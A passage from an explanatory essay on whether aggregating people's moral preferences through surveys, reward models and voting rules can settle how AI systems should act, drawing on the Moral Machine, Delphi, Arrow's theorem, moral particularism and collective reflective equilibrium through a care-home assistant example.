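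Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that, when there is hidden context, a reward model trained with the usual formula ranks replies by their Borda count. They assume unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. An option's Borda count here is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. With only two options this is a majority vote, so a reward model would rank the care-home alert first, by 60 to 40. With three options the result can differ from a majority vote.

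Suppose the system can alert the daughter, tell a nurse, or do nothing. The sixty rank these options in that order. The forty rank telling a nurse first, doing nothing second, and alerting the daughter last.

| Option | Preferred to the alert | Preferred to telling a nurse | Preferred to doing nothing | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the daughter | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tell a nurse | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
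| Do nothing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The alert beats each of the others head to head, but telling a nurse has the highest Borda count, so the reward model would put it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures of Borda-like rules. Here it looks like a sensible compromise, since telling a nurse is nobody's last choice. But the result depends on the designers' list of options, and that should worry them. If they leave out "do nothing", which nobody ranked first, the alert wins by 60 to 40.

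A hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the harm more clearly. A company trains a chatbot to help American school students apply to college, and asks its customers which replies they find helpful. Most of the customers are well off and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. This slightly improves the replies for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college. Nobody has answered wrongly, and the two groups do not disagree, because each could accept that the other should hear about different things. The problem is that the chatbot has no information about which group a user belongs to, much as the care-home designers lacked the fact about consent.

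### When people use the same words

Designers could avoid comparisons and ask people to describe what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses 1,500 such descriptions from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to write two to five sentences as if they were instructing an AI model how to behave. One researcher sorted the answers by the values they mentioned, and a second person independently sorted a tenth of them.

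Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of respondents. No other value reached 25 per cent. Most of those who wanted truthfulness asked only for facts or accuracy, but those who elaborated wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on experts and cite its sources, and some wanted unpopular or politically incorrect views. A designer who knows that about half of the respondents value truth therefore still does not know what the model should say about a disputed question.

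Respondents disagreed on other matters. Of the 229 who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 106 were in favour and 38 against. Some people attached conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it.

Comparisons between two replies can capture some of these conditions, although *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* concludes that they cannot. A reward model scores a reply together with the request, so it can learn that swearing is acceptable when a user has asked for it. It will have more trouble with conditions that do not appear in the request, such as whether the user is a child. The survey question also invited people to say how the model should adapt to different contexts, so the answers may exaggerate how often people think of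 such conditions unprompted.

The percentages are rough for other reasons too. The two human coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind in a survey that typically took 13 minutes, and a person who didn't mention honesty may have taken it for granted. The study did not train a reward model on these people's choices, so its account of what such a model would lose is an inference.

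It does contain a little evidence about the choices themselves. The researchers checked 50 of the respondents' conversations with chatbots and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Those users may have cared about truth as much as anyone, but they could not tell which reply was accurate, and a reward model would still have learned from their choices.

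### What better rules and better questions can repair

Defenders of aggregation can accept much of this criticism but reply that it applies only to crude methods, such as merging everyone into one model. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes several agreements for several groups. Its method starts by estimating how much each value matters to each person and which options she thinks serve it. Each person also has a limit on how far she would move. The program shifts people's positions step by step towards those of others within reach, while pulling each person back towards where she began. It cuts the link between two people when their positions end up too far apart. Those who remain connected form a group with a shared position.

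They applied this to 876 people who had taken part in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. With the loosest limits, everyone was in one group. Tighter limits produced three groups, then eight, then 45, many of which contained a single person. In the version with eight groups, one group's top choice was for the municipality to become the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands, while another group ranked this last, a conflict the council would not have seen in a single average.

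Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the limits of compromise from the distances between residents' estimated values. They did not ask the residents how far they would compromise, and no resident agreed to the resulting "agreements". They report that participants did better than under a single consensus, but they measure this by how close the group's position is to a person's own, and small groups of similar people will almost always score well on that. The council also still has to adopt an energy policy. Separate agreements work best where people can live under separate rules, as residents of a care home might with their own alert settings. Separate rules are much harder to apply to cars that share a road.

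Designers can also record disagreement within a single model. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only one. The care-home alert would get a wide range, which would distinguish it from an alert that everybody was indifferent to. In a test on the mixed data about helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected that the two criteria conflicted. When the researchers also made the model cautious about replies with widely spread scores, it was much less likely to favour replies produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. But somebody has to decide how cautious the system should be. A very cautious system would never send the alert, so the forty would always get their way.

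Other rules divide the wins more evenly. A designer could pick one person at random for each decision and follow her weights, a method called random dictatorship. The forty would then prevail in about 40 per cent of cases, and nobody would gain by lying. The objection is that this leaves too much to chance. In the care home, the daughter would hear about a missed dose on some evenings and not on others, for no reason that anyone could give her. Taking the median weight for each feature would remove the randomness, but in a population with two uniform groups the median person always belongs to the majority, so the alert would go out every time. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better rule alone can reconcile people whose values conflict, and suggest that these people also need ways to discuss and argue.

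None of these rules can recover views that people had no chance to express. To learn those views, designers need better questions. They can offer an option for equal treatment, let people answer that they cannot decide, ask for reasons, and add options that the original scenario left out. Feffer (2023), in a plain-language summary of the paper on averaging, mentions that a real car might warn the pedestrians or use an emergency brake. Designers can also repeat questions to find out whether answers are stable, but this demands a lot of participants. Only 29 of the 82 people in the larger kidney study completed all ten sessions, and if only the most patient respondents remain in a survey, its sample has a new bias.

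Better questions could fix the care-home survey completely. If the designers add a line saying whether the resident has agreed to the alert, the forty will approve when the resident has agreed and object when the resident hasn't, and even a simple vote will give the right answer in the first case. So aggregation doesn't have to fail here. But the designers have to learn that consent matters before they can add the line, and they couldn't have learned that from the weights. A comment box might have been enough, if somebody had read the comments, rewritten the question and asked everyone again. It is less clear whether designers can record every relevant circumstance this way.

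## Does knowing what people judge right settle what a system should do?

Suppose the care-home designers have repaired their survey. The question mentions consent, the sample is representative, and people would give the same answers next month. Eighty per cent of them say it is wrong to tell the daughter about a missed dose unless her father has agreed. The designers conclude that the assistant should not tell her without his consent. Their full argument has three steps:

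1. Most people judge that telling her without his consent is wrong.
2. A system should avoid whatever most people judge wrong.
3. Therefore the assistant should not tell her without his consent.

The survey supports the first step, which is descriptive. The second step is normative and easy to leave out because it sounds harmless. Another survey could not establish it. Even if most people agreed that systems should follow the majority, the designers would already have to assume that they should follow the majority before they could act on that result.

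### Why follow the majority?

One possible reason is that crowds tend to be right because individual mistakes cancel out, as when many people guess the number of marbles in a jar. Jiang and colleagues note that a moral realist, who believes some moral claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them, could hope that moral judgements work the same way.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows that, on yes/no questions, majority voting improves on individual judgement only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Someone can count the marbles in a jar to check how accurate people's guesses were, but nobody can check moral judgements this way.

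Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) go further in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They call it a category error to treat morality like a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very near the truth. They also point out that in some parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views. Even if moral questions have true answers, crowds may well be reliable about running a blender at 5am and unreliable about the Roma, and the survey results would look the same in both cases.

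The philosopher John Harris more bluntly compared the Moral Machine to deciding whether the world is flat by finding out which answer people would prefer. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, reply that individuals' moral views, "even those of moral philosophers", don't guarantee moral truth either. They cite research that found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order and wording of the cases. So a designer who replaces "most people" with "most ethicists" in the second step still has to defend that step.

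Relativism could also connect the survey to the conclusion. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs, traditions or practices of a person or group. Paulo and his co-authors think this view fits more easily with giving public preferences some weight. Designers would still have to decide which group matters, the residents or the whole country. If traditions and practices also count, a survey of beliefs gives designers only part of what they need. If only the majority's beliefs count, the first people to oppose slavery in a slave-owning society were wrong until they became the majority.

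A third reason is that people may be entitled to decide certain matters for themselves, even if they decide badly. As Paulo and his co-authors point out, nearly any preference with majority support can become law in a constitutional democracy, provided that it doesn't violate fundamental rights. Nobody has to prove first that it is morally correct. But voters know that they are making a decision, and they can campaign beforehand and change their minds at the next election. The ten thousand strangers in the care-home survey did none of this, and most of them will never live in the home, so they are probably not the people entitled to decide what the assistant tells the daughter.

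### Can a moral answer be only a description?

Delphi's makers say that they only wanted to model what people think, and that drawing prescriptive conclusions would take further arguments, which they don't provide. Talat and his co-authors had denied that a system could model moral judgements without prescribing anything in an earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). A moral judgement is a claim about how an action or a state of the world ought to be, so in their view a system that generates such judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intended.

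They found an example in the first version of the Delphi paper, which put some of Delphi's answers in bold because three of the researchers considered them "approximately correct". One of these answers was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant. "Correct" could have meant only that the answer matched common opinion, but a reader would probably take it as agreement with the advice.

In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and her colleagues responded by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey. Since 1981, the survey's researchers have asked thousands of people about their moral views and published the most common answers by country, without endorsing those answers or trying to create norms. Jiang and her colleagues say people can interpret Delphi's outputs in the same way.

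Delphi is only partly comparable to a survey. A survey table shows who answered and how many disagreed, whereas Delphi just prints "it's rude". Its makers could have had it print something like "most of the American crowdworkers who judged similar cases called this rude, but about a fifth did not", which would be a description even though a machine generated it for a user. Talat et al. therefore overstate their case when they write that providing ethical judgements is normative "regardless of context". An interpreter can translate a judge's sentence for a defendant without sentencing anyone. But the wording matters a great deal, and Delphi's output is worded as a verdict. Jiang et al. themselves say that people tend to read intentions into generated text and that there is a risk of systems like Delphi becoming moral authorities, and they oppose using it for advice.

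They also applied their own standards when they tested Delphi. They gave it statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each about a particular group, such as "poor people should have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements when they were about the world as it is, and with 0.2 per cent when they were about how it should be. The researchers counted every disagreement as an error. They then collected more judgements, many on questions about race, gender and other identities, and trained a new version that made fewer such errors. This was reasonable, but if the crowdworkers look down on homeless people, an accurate description of their views would include that. Calling that view an error requires a standard other than what people think. Jiang and her co-authors acknowledge this and call their aims "primarily descriptive",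 with some allowance for counteracting bias.

A system that acts is even less able to limit itself to describing people's judgements. If the care-home assistant told the daughter that 80 per cent of people would object to its answering her, it would still be withholding the information. Somebody decided that it should withhold it, and the percentage alone doesn't justify that decision.

Talat and colleagues also object to how such a system treats disagreement. Moral views change because people argue with the majority, as opponents of slavery did, but users of a model built from existing judgements have nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". Suppose a resident thinks the assistant treats his daughter unfairly. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgements have never heard of him, and perhaps none of them holds the view that their combined judgements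 produce. The company can say it only followed public opinion. For these reasons, Talat and colleagues consider such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

They would prefer machines to have ordinary safety features such as seat belts, which need no understanding of ethics to protect people. The example suits cars better than the care home. Designers could avoid the daughter's question by keeping medical records off the assistant, but they would then have decided that she gets no answer.

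### Public opinion as advice

The makers of the Moral Machine claim much less than the second step. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, Awad and Levine write that crowdsourcing should have a "modest yet valuable" role in policy, and that nobody should program the Moral Machine's results directly into cars. They see it as a supplement to the ways in which officials already learn what the public thinks. Opinion polls are expensive to run on a large scale, and often don't reveal people's reasons. When an American agency invites public comments on a new regulation, those who respond are mostly people who already follow the subject closely and can read the technical language. An online game reaches many more people, and researchers can work out what influenced the answers. (It doesn't ask for reasons either.)

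Awad and Levine think knowing the public's view is useful even to experts who reject it, because those experts will have to explain their decision to people who disagree. It might also help when experts can't agree. For example, the German commission on automated driving recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Awad and Levine suspect that the commission combined two contradictory opinions, and suggest that policymakers could use citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker.

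Using the crowd's judgements as a tiebreaker would give the crowd more influence than the term suggests, because it would decide the hardest questions, where experts are most likely to be divided. Policymakers would need a reason to trust the crowd on those questions, and disagreement among experts is a weak one. The rest of the defence is sound as long as policymakers can use the data to answer their question.

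In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques says that knowing what people judge right doesn't settle what a system should do, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". People using the Moral Machine judge one crash at a time, but a car manufacturer needs a rule for every crash, and an answer that seems fine for one case may be terrible as a rule. Someone who has to choose between a baby and an elderly man may save the baby. If every car follows that rule, Jaques argues, children can run about safely in a supermarket car park and old people are almost certain to be hit. Sparing lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers also looks reasonable in a single crash, but as a policy it amounts to the death penalty for jaywalking.

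The car park example is exaggerated, since the rule would apply only when a car can't avoid hitting somebody, which should be rare. But even a rare danger is unfair if it always falls on the same people. Rules also change how people behave, which a single scenario can't show. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. In the care home, most people might approve of telling one worried daughter about a missed dose. But if the assistant always told relatives, residents might learn to keep things from it, including things the nurses need to know.

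Researchers could meet part of this objection by asking people to compare rules and telling them the likely effects of each. The survey would be slower and duller, and Jaques wonders whether a game about policies could be as much fun as the Moral Machine. She would also want it to include options that avoid the dilemma, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines. Respondents would be doing much of a policymaker's work, and somebody would still have to decide what to do with their answers.

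### What a vote leaves to the designers

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes moral aggregation from social aggregation, which are easy to confuse. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as privacy, safety and fairness, into a judgement about each option. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

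Their example is a social media company deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. They mark how each of three features of the picture bears on the two options.

| | The child is naked | The photo is in the public domain | The photo is historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | favourable | neutral | unfavourable |
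| Leave it up | unfavourable | favourable | favourable |

If the company counts favourable marks, leaving the photo up wins by two to one. If it permits only options with at least two favourable marks, leaving the photo up is the only permissible choice. If any unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible. All three rules use the same marks, so the company has to make a moral choice between the rules.

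If the company asked a thousand users whether to remove the picture, each user would have to weigh the child's nakedness against the history, and the company would see only the verdicts. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves the moral choices without removing them, often to places where they are harder to see. The company would also have to make new choices about the vote itself. Baum and Slavkovik credit this argument to *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by a different Baum, Seth Baum, who divides these choices into three: who has standing, how to measure their views and how to combine them.

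All three can change the result even when everyone answers accurately. Suppose the care home holds its own vote on whether the assistant may tell a daughter who visits every week about her father's missed dose, when he has left no instructions.

| | Residents | Relatives | Nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her | 5 | 18 | 4 | 27 |
| Don't tell her | 15 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

If everybody has standing, telling her wins by 27 to 23. If only the residents do, because it is their medical information, telling her loses by 15 to 5. The result also depends on how the votes are combined. If each group gets one vote, telling her loses by two to one. Measurement matters too, because the home could have asked about relatives in general instead of a daughter who visits every week. If three of the relatives then thought of an estranged brother and changed their answers, telling would lose by 26 to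 24.

The home can't settle these choices by holding another vote, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in that one. Nor can it look for a rule that has every desirable property. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule for producing a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
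- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why removing "do nothing" from the care-home list changed the winner. Designers have to give up at least one condition, and they will choose which one partly for moral reasons.

Some questions may not belong in a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that certain decisions should be left to the individual. A person who considers nudity wrong might want her phone to block it, but a global average of what people find acceptable would override her on a matter that is hers to decide. If the father's medicine is also such a matter, the home should ask him and ignore the other 49 people.

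Social aggregation can still be useful. People who disagree about a decision can often agree on how to make it, as the losers of most elections do. Changing the question from "may the assistant tell her?" to "who should decide?" may therefore be progress, provided that everyone can see that it has changed. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but they want designers to state the assumptions behind it and let people challenge and revise them.

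### Testing opinions against theories

The most convincing middle position treats the survey as evidence to be examined. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that policymakers should neither disregard preferences like those from the Moral Machine nor let them determine policy directly. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls developed for moral philosophy. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with general principles and adjusts one or the other until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public.

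*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a process in which policymakers collect people's intuitions about a range of cases, then apply several ethical theories to the same cases. Where a theory and an intuition conflict, they modify one of them and try again. Using several theories matters because, if they used only one, somebody would have to choose it.

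Policymakers could, for example, apply three tests to the preferences found in the Moral Machine's results. The utilitarian test is which rule produces the most well-being, and the egalitarian test is whether a rule treats people as equals. The third test, Rawls's veil of ignorance, is which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. The preference for saving more lives does well on these tests. If a car must hit either one person or two, someone who doesn't know which of the three she will be has a two in three chance of surviving if the rule is to save the larger group, and a one in three chance if the rule is to save the smaller. Utilitarians would also favour saving the larger group, and many egalitarians would accept it because each life counts equally.

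Egalitarians would immediately reject the preference for saving executives over homeless people. A utilitarian might defend it if executives did more good for others, but Jaques points out that people can't tell this from a job title or a suit, and a car is even less able to. Policymakers could therefore set this preference aside, however many people shared it, and explain why.

The preference for sparing the young is harder to settle. A utilitarian can support it because the young have more years to lose, while an egalitarian may agree with the German commission that age should not count. The method doesn't give an answer here, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* concedes that it is unclear how to decide whether to modify the theory or the intuition.

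Even so, this approach replaces the second step of the designers' argument with a claim that is much easier to defend, that a system should avoid what people judge wrong when that judgement survives comparison with other cases and with the best available theories. It can also begin with contradictory judgements. Talat and colleagues had objected that a moral model built from conflicting opinions would contradict itself, and Jiang and colleagues replied that moral philosophers always start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. That reply defends reflective equilibrium well, but it is less convincing for Delphi, which called practising the drums okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm. A person who noticed she had said both would take one back, but Delphi has no step in which anyone compares its answers and revises them. Jiang and colleagues accept that it doesn't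 resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require.

The method gives a lot of power to whoever revises the judgements. Rawls wanted these people to know the relevant facts, reason logically and be able to imagine the position of everyone affected. But two groups like this could start from the same survey and reach different policies, and a group that wanted a particular result could choose theories that supported it. In the care home, an ethics committee might decide that the 80 per cent who objected to telling the daughter had underestimated the danger of a missed dose, and overrule them. Even if the committee had excellent reasons, the father could still ask why it revised his opinion without talking to him.

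## Is ethics too dependent on its situation to be aggregated?

Adding one line about consent repaired the care-home survey. Pink could accept that repair and still predict that the next survey will fail for want of some other line, because if nobody can mine ethics, the repairs never end. An argument for that conclusion might run as follows:

1. Moral judgement responds to the particulars of a case.
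2. Nobody can list in advance all the particulars that might matter.
3. The practices that give these particulars their weight keep changing, partly because of the technology itself.
4. Aggregation needs fixed descriptions of cases, and answers that designers can compare with one another.
5. So aggregation leaves out part of what makes people's answers ethical judgements.

The weak form of the conclusion is harmless, because every summary leaves something out. A train timetable, for example, omits the weather and is still useful. The argument should worry designers only if the missing information could change the verdict and they cannot restore it.

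### How particulars change a judgement

Philosophers have developed the first step as moral particularism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists believe that an act's moral status depends on how the features of its particular context combine, and that no exceptionless principles determine it. Their best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, relies on holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another. He illustrates this with colour. If a cushion looks red to someone, she normally has a reason to believe it is red. But if she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Moral reasons seem able to reverse in the same way. The pleasure a joke gives is usually a reason to tell it, but if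 the pleasure comes from humiliating a man at the next table, it makes telling the joke worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* contrasts Dancy with the earlier W. D. Ross. Ross thought that certain considerations, such as having made a promise, always create a prima facie duty, which a more important duty may outweigh. He saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall. Dancy doubts even principles of prima facie duty.

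The voting system built from the Moral Machine data conflicts with both philosophers. It gives each feature of a crash a fixed weight and settles every conflict by addition. But a statistician can accommodate holism by adding a term for two features that occur together:

utility = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

Let x₁ be the pleasure the joke gives, and let x₂ be 1 if it humiliates somebody and 0 if it doesn't. If β₁ is 2 and β₁₂ is −5, each unit of pleasure adds 2 to the score of a harmless joke and subtracts 3 from the score of a cruel one. The voting system's 23 features would need 253 interaction terms for pairs and 1,771 for triples. Nobody would write these by hand, but a neural network can learn from examples which combinations matter. Holism is therefore an objection to simple weighted sums, but not to more flexible models.

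Particularism even gives aggregation some support. Particularists start with individual cases, as Delphi's makers did, and Dancy denies that people need principles to be reliable. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* explains his view with two imaginary agents. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, and Patty because she assesses the reasons correctly in each case. A designer could hope to make something like Patty from enough examples. Dancy might doubt that this would work, but whatever lets a person learn from past cases without principles might let a machine do so too.

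Anthropologists who study ordinary ethics raise a different difficulty. Lambek (2013), in *Immanence of Ethics*, argues that ethics belongs to social life itself and is "ordinary before it is extraordinary". *Ordinary Ethics*, a volume he edited in 2010, treats ethics as intrinsic to action and practice. Das, in *What Does Ordinary Ethics Look Like*, adds that how anthropologists understand ordinary ethics affects how they do ethnography. A nurse who lowers her voice when she mentions a resident's incontinence has acted well without reaching a verdict that anyone could collect, and she might be puzzled if a researcher asked her for one. A survey records only the verdicts people can state when asked. This limit applies to surveys in particular, since a researcher who filmed the ward could at least record what the nurse did.

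### Which particulars, and for how long?

Within AI research, *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest defence of the second step. It draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know. The paper defines a situation as the combination of a user, an AI system and a context at one point in time. On this account, a "near infinite" number of factors in a situation may shape how somebody understands a value.

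They argue that values vary in interpretation, in the means of realising them and in relative importance, and use hate speech to illustrate all three. Blaming immigrants for all our problems would be hate speech to some people and a political opinion to others. The means vary too, since a person can express hatred with a racial slur or with a mild remark that certain people don't belong in the neighbourhood. People who agree on what counts as hate speech may still disagree about how much freedom of speech to give up to prevent it.

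Agreeing on what a value means doesn't settle how to act on it either. Suppose a bank and a clinic both accept that fairness means doing the best for whoever is worst off. According to Arzberger and colleagues, the bank should then worry most about approving loans that people can't repay, and the clinic about missing an illness. The same idea of fairness leads them to guard against opposite kinds of error.

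But nearly all of the near-infinite factors are irrelevant to any particular decision. The colour of the father's slippers probably has no bearing on whether the assistant should tell his daughter about a missed dose. *Turning on Default Reasons* describes a related problem for particularists as "flattening the moral landscape". If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, slippers seem to have the same moral status as promises. Some particularists reply that certain features are reasons by default and stop being reasons only when something unusual interferes. The paper finds most versions of this reply implausible or inadequate, but the reply would work well enough as a method for designers, who can begin with consent, pain and promises. How often the right answer then depends on something they left out is an empirical question, which the argument that anything could matter doesn't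 answer.

The design scholar Nassim JafariNaimi argues in *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2018) that nobody should program cars to choose victims. Supporters of self-driving cars present such choices as a necessary trade-off for fewer accidents, but she rejects that trade-off as false. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) quotes three reasons she gives for distrusting principles taken from crash scenarios: real ethical situations are deeply uncertain, a person's own place in them matters greatly, and the consequences of an action spread far beyond its immediate outcome. The Moral Machine excluded all three features, since its visitors knew who would die, were not in the scene themselves, and saw nothing of what followed the crash.

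JafariNaimi's title says that cars must not be programmed to kill, but she concludes more cautiously that such principles "may or may not serve similar ethical situations encountered in real life". Nyholm defends the comparison with the trolley problem, the puzzle about when it is permissible to kill one person to save several, such as by diverting a runaway trolley. He thinks that even where the comparison fails, working out how real crashes differ from the puzzle helps to clarify what matters in them. That is a good reason to discuss the scenarios, but a weaker reason to fit a car's behaviour to people's answers.

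Ordinary driving may be harder to describe than a crash. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich recalls his surprise that engineers at Stanford spent their meetings on how a self-driving car should approach a pedestrian crossing. He came to think that mundane situations like this raise harder and broader ethical questions than extreme ones. A driver who sees a woman at the kerb looking at her phone has to guess whether she means to cross, whether she has noticed the car, and how much it would frighten her if the car kept coming, none of which appears in the description "pedestrian at crossing".

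A good list of particulars can also go out of date. In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) describe the ethics of professions such as medicine and law as historically contingent and never fixed. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) warns that AI systems may themselves destroy the practices that make human values meaningful. She compares this with eighteenth-century German forestry, in which foresters planted timber trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, but the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease, and no one noticed this damage for several generations.

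The forest is only an analogy, but something similar could easily happen in a care home. Suppose relatives now phone the ward, and the nurses decide on each call how much to tell them. Once the assistant starts reporting missed doses, the relatives may stop phoning, and the nurses would lose the conversations in which they learned whom each resident trusted. A survey from the previous year would then describe a practice that the assistant had ended.

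### Answers that resist comparison

To combine answers, designers need them in a common form, usually a choice or a score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this form leaves out too much, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Many of these values are "thick" concepts, such as health, beauty or humour, which both describe and evaluate something. Even judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what somebody else was trying to do and whether the act made it easier.

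Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. For example, a piano teacher who cares about both kindness and honesty might tell a nervous beginner that his playing is coming along nicely, but tell a student with an audition next week that his left hand is a mess. Her values are the same in both lessons, but she weighs them differently. A designer who recorded only her remark to the beginner could not predict what she would tell the other student.

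Sometimes people can't finish weighing the considerations in a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine somebody who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may feel unable to say which is better, even though she isn't indifferent. Suppose she learns that a job abroad would pay her slightly more than she expected. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would lead her to emigrate. If she is still torn, no pair of numbers can represent how she saw the original options. They can't be equal, because she wasn't indifferent, or unequal, because she didn't prefer either option.

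This causes trouble for the main theoretical argument for combining preferences, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and that the AI system's preferences obey them too. It also assumes that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

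U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights w stay the same whatever the outcome. The theorem's completeness axiom requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. The woman who is still torn does neither, so she has no utility function to include in the sum. Even if everybody had one, somebody would still have to justify the weights, because the theorem doesn't determine how much one person's utility counts against another's.

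Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think scores can be useful in some contexts. People who are buying groceries or planning a journey are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result. Problems arise when designers carry scores from one context into another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that when people rate a chatbot's replies for harmlessness, their ratings are evidence about what that standard requires, even if they would have preferred to read other replies. Somebody still has to choose the standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant.

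### Three meanings of "contingent"

Critics who call ethics contingent may mean that it varies between places. Taking off her shoes may be how a guest shows respect in one house, but it would embarrass her hosts in another. Both families may believe that guests should respect their hosts, and both may be right about what respect requires in their own home.

"Contingent" can also mean that a moral outlook has a history and might have turned out differently. If the campaigns against slavery had failed, more people might accept it today. They would be mistaken, just as doctors who didn't know about germs were mistaken if they thought washing their hands made no difference.

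A third meaning is that people make their values through practice. *Values as hypotheses* (JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, 2015) follows the philosopher John Dewey in treating values as hypothetical until people confirm them through action. JafariNaimi lists her criticism of moral algorithms in cars as one extension of this idea. Suppose a family wants to spend more time together and bans phones at dinner. After a month they notice that their teenage son, who used to show them things on his phone, has stopped talking. They now understand better what they meant by being together, which they couldn't have explained in a questionnaire a month earlier.

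None of these meanings by itself makes moral truth relative to a group. The family's hypothesis failed, which could not have happened if being together were whatever they thought it was. Arzberger and colleagues also hold that situated values need a normative basis, and offer act utilitarianism as an example. Act utilitarians apply one principle to everyone, that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but which act does so depends entirely on the circumstances. Lambek likewise tries to get beyond relativism without resorting to abstract universalism. A critic arguing for relativism would also have to claim that only a group's own beliefs or practices can make a moral claim true, and the argument against aggregation doesn't need that premise.

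### Adding the context as data

Designers can answer much of this by describing cases more fully. The Moral Machine voting system reduced each outcome to 23 numbers, but a current language model can read many pages of prose. The care home could give it the nurses' notes on the father, and it might find that in March he asked to hear any news about his heart before his family did. Designers can therefore include a detail without listing it in advance or foreseeing that it will matter, so the second step gives the argument much less support.

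Models also learn a good deal about evaluative language from text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models might approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, but doubted that models of the time could reason reliably about nuanced moral questions. Models have improved greatly since then. Asscher and Musolesi argue that models pick up professional ethics in training because professions conduct their ethical arguments in words. They leave how well models have learned these ethics to be determined by testing.

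Even the anthropologists' own examples support the designers here. Schmer-Galunder retells the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's observation that the same movement of an eyelid can be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. She also describes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men made seemingly foolish financial bets because their allegiances and reputations were at stake. Readers who had never been to Bali understood this context from Geertz's written account, so words can convey it.

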